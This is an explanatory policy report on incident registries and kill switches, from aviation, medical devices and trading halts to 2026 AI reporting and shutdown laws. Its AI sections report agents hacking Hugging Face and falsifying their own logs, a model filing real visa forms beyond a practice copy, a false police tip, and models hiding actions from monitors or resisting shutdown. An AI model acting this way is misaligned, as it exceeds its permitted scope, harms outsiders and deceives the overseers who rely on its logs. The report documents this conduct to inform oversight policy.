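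The United crew had detected the problem and filed a report, but reports were not being pooled. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots were still wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

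NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the person who sent it, and remove names before adding it to the database. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, except those about accidents or crimes. If it learns of a pilot's mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it normally waives the penalty. To qualify, the pilot must have filed a report within 10 days, made the mistake inadvertently, and had a clean record for the previous five years.

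A reader could infer from these rules alone that pilots had been afraid of the regulator. The system has received about two million reports. NASA can warn people about a hazard but cannot make anyone fix it, so fixes still depend on the FAA, the airlines and the airports.

### Devices: fewer than one problem in a hundred

The FDA has required makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries since 1984. But makers can report only what they hear about, and most failures happen in hospitals. In 1986 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious a problem was, the less likely anyone was to report it.

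The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 made hospitals and nursing homes report too. They have 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. The Act also keeps a hospital's report out of private lawsuits unless the hospital knew it was false. Congress probably added that clause because hospitals were worried about being sued.

The rules did not make reporting complete or prompt. In a 2025 BMJ study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million reports from manufacturers. About 71 percent arrived within the 30-day limit, and about 9 percent took more than six months. Many of the others had missing or invalid dates.

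Even reports filed on time can end up where nobody can use them. For years the FDA let some device makers report familiar problems in bulk to a database that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that this database had received reports of at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. In 2016 the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one. A surgeon who checked the public database would have thought staplers were much safer than they were. The FDA closed the programme in 2019 and released the data.

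### Software and finance: common names and common clocks

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the internet and overloaded the computers it reached. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. Researchers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but many sites had disconnected themselves for protection and could not receive the instructions by email. Within weeks the US defence research agency DARPA funded a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, known as CERT. It had a 24-hour telephone hotline, which people could call even when the network was down.

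By the late 1990s many organisations kept lists of software flaws, but each used its own names. Someone with two security tools could not easily tell whether the tools had found two flaws or the same one twice. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, proposed a common list in 1999. The list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened that year with 321 entries and now has more than 300,000. Each entry gives a flaw a number and a short description, which is enough for separate databases to refer to the same flaw.

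The financial registry came out of the sudden US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Regulators needed nearly five months to publish a full reconstruction, partly because order records were scattered across many exchanges and brokers in different formats. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks every order from start to finish. Firms must report by the next morning and keep their clocks closely synchronised, presumably because investigators need to know the sequence of orders to work out what caused what. The SEC had proposed the trail only 20 days after the crash, so it was almost certainly working on the idea before the crash.

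Unlike the other three registries, the audit trail records ordinary orders as well as harmful ones. It is expensive, and critics have worried about the personal data it stores. But the record exists even if nobody has recognised a failure yet, and investigators can compare harmful orders with ordinary ones.

### Why a count is not a rate

Most registries hold only failures, and only some of those. Let *N* be the number of times people use a product, *p* the share of uses that fail, and *r* the share of failures that someone reports. The number of reports is:

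R = N × p × r

The registry shows R, the number of reports, while a patient or regulator usually wants to know *p*, the chance that a device fails in a given use. Suppose two devices each have 100 reports. Hospitals used the first a million times and reported half its failures, so it failed 200 times, or in 0.02 percent of uses. They used the second 50,000 times and reported 1 percent of its failures, so it failed 10,000 times, or in 20 percent of uses, which is a thousand times the first device's rate.

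The missing denominator, *N*, is sometimes available from sales figures. The reporting share is harder to find because it requires a separate search for failures that nobody reported, like the one GAO did in 1986. The share can also change, so if reports double after a scandal, the product may be getting worse or people may have started looking for failures.

Registries are still good at showing that a failure can happen and how, though they are much weaker at showing how often. A few detailed reports can reveal a hazard that nobody knew about, and the United crew's single near miss would have been enough to warn TWA.

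### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers found that agents they were running had acted on real systems without being told to. The dates matter under reporting laws.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer detected it | When it gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | May to July | Some traffic in May, its significance in July | July |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | – | About a month before notice | A month after detection |
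| Google's Gemini and three companies | – | – | 18 September, nearly two months late |
| Anthropic model and US visa forms | May and August | – | October |
| Anthropic model and Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

The Hugging Face incident was the largest. About 700 agents joined the attack on the company's servers, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs, which is a problem for any registry that relies on those logs as evidence.

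*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the next two cases and gives intervals instead of full dates. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared early findings before finishing its own investigation. Google's model got into the systems of three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public only after the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's explanation that the model believed its actions were within the scope of the test.

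Anthropic's two cases involved no break-in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that one model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete applications over the two months. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the matter itself. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and the police complained that the company had taken about two months to detect and report it.

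Anthropic had also disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed incidents of its own. The series of disclosures since July doesn't prove that agents misbehaved more often in the autumn. Companies may have looked harder after the first case, and nobody has published how many test runs had no incidents.

The delays came at different steps. In Philadelphia, detection was slow, but notice followed within days or weeks. In Australia, the company knew about the incident but waited to give notice. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident could have shortened the Australian delay but would hardly have shortened the one in Philadelphia. For Hugging Face, it is unclear whether the deadline would start with the first odd traffic in May or with the audit in July.

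### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act's definition has four branches:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
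- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The Act reserves "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

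At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency services office said the OpenAI incident had not met the threshold. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. Three of the branches clearly did not apply, since nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

It is less clear whether the incident falls under the deception branch. Agents that falsify their logs are deceiving their developer, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test designed to bring out deception. The state could still decide that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That is hard to judge from outside the company, and a developer that decides it has nothing to report will not supply the evidence needed to check.

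The narrow threshold was partly a political choice. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits, raising the revenue level at which the stricter duties apply from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowing several definitions. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his broader earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

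*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself has asked for a tougher law. California's attorney general is also investigating the incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules and warns that California must ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. By that standard, the threshold is seriously flawed because it excluded the best evidence of the year.

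New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the beginning of 2027, cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The deadline applies only to incidents that meet the laws' definition, which Fischer and Presta point out is essentially California's. They add that no agent breakout so far has clearly met it. The visa forms and the police tip are further from the threshold than the Hugging Face incident was.

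SB 53 also lets California accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. Under the statute's text, as published by Counsel Stack, the federal standard must be equivalent or stricter, and it can be a guidance document.

### Was the European duty any broader?

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, whose providers must report to national authorities. They normally have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They can file an incomplete report first and add to it later, as OpenAI wished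 it had done in Australia.

Article 73 is of little use for the 2026 incidents. The rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and an experimental agent in a developer's laboratory would probably not count as high-risk anyway. The dispute is therefore about Article 55.

Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable depends partly on whether it was "serious". Under the Act, a serious incident must cause death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack did any of these. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future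 incidents may not be.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to a model still under test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend to run a test on Hugging Face's servers, so the case fits neither category well. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models that companies never release. If that view is wrong, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house without having to report on it to anyone.

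OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the Office had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models' use.

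Formal proceedings had not begun by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that they could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3 percent of yearly sales, and the Commission may be able to impose one without settling the argument about "serious incidents". People familiar with the matter suggested that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

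### The federal guidance of October 2026

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list rules written for other purposes that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no loss to investors, may not have to tell anyone.

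In early October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer reports that it then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. No statute clearly backs the demand.

The next day the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits their operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. The actions need not harm outsiders. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident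 but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

This definition fits the 2026 cases much better than the state laws do. The visa forms qualify because the operator had limited the model to a practice copy, and the false tip qualifies as an unauthorised message to an outsider, which is one of the guidance's examples. Gemini's belief that it was within the test's scope would not excuse it, since the definition depends on the limits the operator set. An attack that has no victim, or that a monitor stops in time, would also leave a record.

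The definition has gaps. "Significant" is vague, and the agencies leave a severity scoring system to future work. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the guidance does not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition also excludes cases where a system does what its operator wants but gets it wrong. Michigan's fraud system, for example, falsely accused tens of thousands of people without defeating any limits.

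The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to public disclosure:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained staff and drills |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | Keeping and analysing evidence; limiting or shutting down the activity |
| Recover | Checking containment before agents resume |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

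Some details of the guidance plainly match what had gone wrong. It calls for developers to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and Hoefer notes that it also calls for logs that are hard to tamper with. But a reporting channel does little if companies can choose not to use it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes work still to come on information sharing and on who is responsible for what. It draws on a May meeting of more than 400 people, held before any of these incidents became public.

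### GovAI's seven recommendations

The research organisation GovAI published a more demanding plan in September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and voluntary disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It makes seven recommendations, and most of them correspond to a weakness that the 2026 cases exposed:

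- *Include near misses in mandatory reporting.* This is the lesson of the United crew in 1974.
- *Cover training, evaluation and internal use.* The Hugging Face, Gemini and Anthropic cases all arose in testing.
- *Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.* OpenAI let outside researchers study its case, but only for an 18-day period that began long after the first warning signs. They agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.
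- *Make it easier to trace an action to the agent behind it.* Reuters connected OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, but only in September.
- *Specify which data developers must preserve.* An investigator cannot reconstruct an incident from logs that a company has deleted or an agent has altered.
- *Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports.* A safe harbour protects someone from a penalty if they meet certain conditions.
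- *Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons.* GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely, or outsiders to investigate.

The list covers all six steps of a report's life except, perhaps, detection. Requiring a developer to report near misses doesn't make it notice more problems, and in Philadelphia the developer took two months to notice. Agents also run in huge numbers, and if every small departure from instructions were a near miss, a few officials could receive more reports than they could read. The FDA already gets over two million device reports a year. A workable rule would probably need a severity scale, with full reports for the worst cases and simple counts for the rest. Those counts should include the total number of runs, which would supply the missing denominator.

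### Safe harbours and accountability

Hoefer explains that companies may resist honest reporting because a good report records what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards fell short, which is exactly what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. Without protection, a company's lawyers will have good reasons to make its reports late and vague. Aviation and hospital reporting systems address this by limiting how others can use a report.

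The comparison with aviation is limited because NASA's system mostly protects individuals who made an honest mistake and gained nothing by it, while an AI developer is a company that decides how much to spend on monitoring and how quickly to run its next test. The makers of the Dalkon Shield and the Buick Roadmaster knew about dangers that their customers did not. A broad safe harbour would have protected these companies even though they kept quiet, as long as they eventually filed a report.

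Incident reporting is already compulsory for one AI product, the automated car. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and the company later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Regulators could catch the omission because they obtained the car's video and compared it with Cruise's account. An incident involving an AI agent inside a lab may not leave such a clear record.

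A narrow safe harbour could avoid most of these problems. It could bar penalties based on the report itself but leave the underlying logs open to courts and investigators. It could also cover only companies that file quickly, tell the people affected and do not lie. OpenAI would have lost the protection in Australia by waiting a month. The argument for immunity is strongest for near misses, since no victim loses a claim and the registry would otherwise have no record of them. It is much weaker for incidents that harm outsiders, because the victims may find out anyway.

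If safe harbour protection depends on filing soon after discovery, a company that monitors its agents poorly can discover an incident late and still qualify. The safe harbour would therefore need a minimum standard of monitoring, or something like Mondale's test of what the maker should have known.

Who collects the reports may matter as much as the legal protection. Few pilots filed reports under the FAA's promise of leniency until NASA took over collecting them. The White House has assigned an official in a department that also buys AI systems to design its process, and developers may hesitate to report their failures to a customer.

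### What the voluntary databases add

Several groups with no legal power already record AI failures. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, which now holds more than 1,000 incidents, mostly from news reports. Another collection, AIAAIC, began in 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Bot Mutiny keeps a public tracker of incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

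These databases accept reports of failures that no reporting law covers, such as wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, fake images of real people and dangerous advice from chatbots. They can group similar cases from different companies and countries. A developer can search them before releasing a product, as an airline can search NASA's reports. They may be the only lasting record of many small harms.

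They depend heavily on publicity, however. The Gemini incident could not have entered a database built from news until a newspaper asked about it, and near misses rarely make the news. An editor usually has no access to a company's logs, cannot make the company answer questions, and cannot find out whether it fixed the problem. Definitions vary between databases, so an event may appear in one and not in another. AI failures also have no identifier as widely used as the CVE number to link the entries.

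Counts of AI incidents are even less reliable than counts of medical device failures. Michigan's 44,000 false fraud findings can be recorded as a single entry, and so can one embarrassing answer from a chatbot. The yearly total may rise because there are more failures, because AI is used more, or because more journalists are covering it. And most people who are wrongly refused a loan or a benefit by an automated system never contact a reporter.

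## Kill switches: stopping a system in time

A kill switch has to work while the harm is still happening, whereas a registry may need months of reports before anyone sees a pattern. The damage done before a system stops depends on how fast the system causes it and how long it takes to notice the problem, decide to stop and carry out the decision. If a system causes damage quickly, a kill switch that works well on slower machines can be useless.

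Engineers and regulators use four main kinds of kill switch. A *manual stop* is operated by a person, like the red button on a lathe. An *interlock* prevents a system from entering an unsafe state, like the one that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. A *circuit breaker*, such as a stock exchange's trading halt, is triggered automatically. An *order from an authority* comes from outside the operation, usually from a regulator.

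| Design | Trigger | Who acts | Speed | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual stop | A person notices something wrong | The operator | Seconds at best, often much longer | Wherever the system happened to be, unless its designers planned a safe stop |
| Interlock | An unsafe condition is about to arise | The device itself | Before the harm | Still in a safe state |
| Circuit breaker | A measurement crosses a threshold | The device itself | Usually seconds or less | Paused, often with a set time for restarting |
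| Authority's order | An official finds a danger | The official orders, the operator carries it out | Hours or days | Whatever the order specifies, until the official lifts it |

The last column is easy to neglect. Someone has to work out beforehand what "off" should mean for each system, because cutting power to a lathe makes it safe, while cutting power to an aircraft's flight computer endangers the aircraft.

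### The Therac-25: an interlock moved into software

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. The machine could aim a weak electron beam directly at the patient or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it could kill the patient.

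An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent radiation overdoses. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The software could miss a correction made while the Therac-25 was setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine fired the strong beam with no target in place. It then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to continue,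 and the machine fired again. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but the patient probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second.

Only an interlock could have prevented the first overdose. The overdose was over before anyone could have reached a manual stop button, and the operator saw nothing on the screen that would have been a reason to press one.

The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison because its software had the same error. At a University of Chicago facility, students learning to use a Therac-20 kept blowing its fuses by entering instructions in odd ways. After hearing about the Texas accidents, a physicist there worked out why. The hardware had made the error harmless but had also hidden it. Each blown fuse was a near miss that nobody had reported as one. AECL could therefore look at years of safe treatment and conclude that the hardware wasn't needed. It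 eventually added hardware to the Therac-25 that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

### Market halts, from 1987 to 2010

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 22.6 percent. Part of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large investors limited their losses by selling futures contracts as prices fell. Each round of sales pushed prices lower, which then required more sales.

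In January 1988, a presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady argued that the markets for shares, futures and options were really one market, so halting only one would send sellers to the others. It recommended circuit breakers that the markets would agree on in advance and apply together. The crash had already caused worse halts, as order systems jammed and some dealers stopped answering their telephones.

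Fixed thresholds need occasional review. The first market-wide breakers took effect in October 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, then about 12 percent, would stop trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 would stop it for two. The exchanges later raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but share prices rose much faster. On 27 October 1997 both breakers tripped in one afternoon, and the market closed early after a fall of about 7 percent, less than a third of the 1987 fall. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year.

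The crash of 6 May 2010 did not trigger the market-wide breaker. The Dow was down about 9 percent at its worst, just short of the 10 percent threshold, and a 10 percent fall that late in the afternoon would not have stopped trading anyway. Some shares fell much further. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, briefly dropped from about $40 to one cent. A five-second automatic pause in one futures contract seems to have helped end the fall, because prices began to recover soon after it. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

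Regulators responded with circuit breakers for single stocks. From June 2010, a price move of 10 percent within five minutes paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes. The first pause, in shares of the Washington Post Company, followed mistaken trades at about double the going price. The breaker worked as designed, but it could pause trading only after a bad trade had happened.

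Price bands, which the SEC approved in 2012, solved that problem by adding an interlock. Exchanges now prevent trades outside a band around the recent average price. For most large stocks, the band extends 5 percent either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The market-wide thresholds also changed. Falls of 7 and 13 percent in the broader S&P 500 index now each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends the day's trading.

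In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the market access rule for brokers that send orders to an exchange. They must have controls that reject orders exceeding a preset limit on the firm's capital or a customer's credit, and that catch obviously mistaken ones. The SEC had proposed the rule in January, before the May crash, because it was worried about brokers who let customers trade directly on exchanges with no checks.

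### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, introduced new software on 1 August 2012, when the market access rule had applied to it for more than a year. A technician had missed one of its eight order-routing servers when copying the new code. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

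Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the whole order had been filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked, and so had removed an interlock, much as AECL did. When the market opened, the eighth server sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced some 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

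After the trading stopped, Knight still had about $6.65 billion of unintended positions. It lost more than $460 million on them, or roughly $10 million for every minute the system ran.

The SEC's order of October 2013, its first case under the market access rule, describes Knight's controls. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions built up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Staff could watch the firm's positions on a screen, but it did not raise an alarm. Before trading began, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. These emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

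Knight also had no written procedure for this kind of emergency, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

Knight had set a $2 million threshold for the account, but it wasn't linked to the servers. A working kill switch would have made the servers stop sending orders once the account passed that threshold. Failing that, someone who could disconnect the servers needed clear permission to do so before anyone understood the bug. Knight's engineers tried to diagnose the problem first, which is reasonable when a fault costs little, but here each minute of diagnosis cost millions.

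The rule itself had similar weaknesses. It let firms design their own controls, and the SEC found the defects in Knight's controls only after the loss. The $12 million fine was less than 3 percent of that loss. The risk of a fine that size was unlikely to persuade Knight to test its controls if the risk of the loss had not.

The market's own circuit breakers were little help because they measured prices, and Knight could lose a huge sum without moving most prices far enough to trip them. None of them measured how much a single firm was trading. Exchanges later began to offer switches that cut off one firm's orders, a safeguard that closely matches the Knight failure.

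### Can a known threshold speed up a fall?

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7 percent, it stopped for the rest of the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the market opening. On 7 January, it fell to the second threshold a minute or two after the first halt ended. The regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January.

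Economists call the suspected cause the *magnet effect*. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994: people who fear that a halt will trap them may sell early, and their sales bring the halt closer. Let *q* be the chance that trading stops before a person can sell, *L* the loss they expect if it traps them, and *c* the extra cost of selling in a hurry. They should sell at once if:

q × L > c

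Suppose being trapped by a halt would cost a person 3 percent and selling in a hurry would cost 0.5 percent. The person should then sell as soon as the chance of a halt exceeds one in six. Each sale lowers the price, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else.

The formula also suggests why China's design was especially risky. The second halt lasted until the next day, which made *L* large. Its threshold was only two percentage points below the first, so *q* was already high when trading resumed after the first halt. In the United States, the second threshold is six points below the first, and crossing it stops trading for only 15 minutes.

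The US breakers tripped on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, but prices never reached the 13 percent threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later found no significant magnet effect. Its members weren't neutral, since they had designed and used the system, but the prices fit their conclusion. China's experience is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only two bad days and investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The magnet effect probably occurs under some designs but is too small to matter under others.

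AI agents may pose the opposite problem. An agent has no obvious reason to hurry towards a limit on its spending or network traffic, but if it has learned where the limit is, it could do harm while staying just below it. This is a reason to monitor several measurements at once, and perhaps to keep some thresholds secret.

### Shutdown rules for AI

Four AI measures since 2024 include or ask for a power to stop, and California's governor has published recommendations that would add another.

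| Measure | What it would stop | On whose order | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A single high-risk system in use | The person overseeing it | Law, but it applies from December 2027 to listed uses and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
| California SB 1047 | Training and operation of the largest models, where the developer controls them | The developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |
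| AI Kill Switch Act | Large commercial models | The developer, or the US Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| California executive order N-9-26 | Nothing directly | Nobody | In force, but it only asked for advice |
| California's November recommendations | Dangerous models | The developer, or the state in an emergency | Proposals that need legislation |

Under the "stop" button clause in Article 14 of the AI Act, the system must come to a halt "in a safe state". Regulators do not get control of the button. The requirement suits a system that sorts job applications, since a person can do the sorting while it is off. It is less suited to agents that work faster than their overseer can read.

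SB 1047 would have required large developers themselves to be able to shut their models down fully, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. They would have had to build this ability before they started training and describe when they would use it. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running such a model.

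Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. R Street's *California’s AI Contradiction* quotes his objection that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He considered a system's size a poor guide to risk and wanted rules based on how risky each use was. The expert report he then commissioned did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic. The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, took what a California State Assembly analysis calls a "light-touch approach" based on transparency.

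The idea came back two years later, after the agent incidents of summer 2026, when the governor revived part of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). As with the 1938 drug law, a crisis helped an existing proposal advance.

#### The federal bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down.

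Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says developers would also have to be able to throttle, or slow down, a model. The bill itself only directs the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to *consider* requiring graduated measures, including throttling, disabling one capability and moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

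DHS could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, but it could not order a shutdown just because it expected one. The term includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. It also covers events that may not have hurt anyone yet, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Including these events is sensible when a danger moves fast, because an order issued only after people had died would come late.

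The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity data so that investigators could still examine the faulty version after the shutdown. It would also have to warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. DHS would have to check that confirmation by audit or inspection.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, a new drug could go on sale if regulators did not respond. A company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company at the bill's revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

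The bill covers much less than its penalties suggest. It applies only to incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. DHS might argue that the test ended when the agents left it, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the term covers the whole episode.

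The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which probably explains the mismatch. Lawmakers used the breach to support the bill, but they are very unlikely to have designed the bill's trigger around the breach.

To be covered, a model must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a model released in March would not be covered until at least the following January, however dangerous it was. DHS would update the definitions every year and could fix this.

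The bill remains in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast.

#### California's second attempt

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, told a state agency to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require a kill switch for the most advanced models. The agency also had to recommend whether an independent organisation should keep verifying that the switch works, a check that Knight lacked. The order itself does not require any company to build a kill switch.

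The governor's office published the recommendations on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, so the developer would have the first chance to act.

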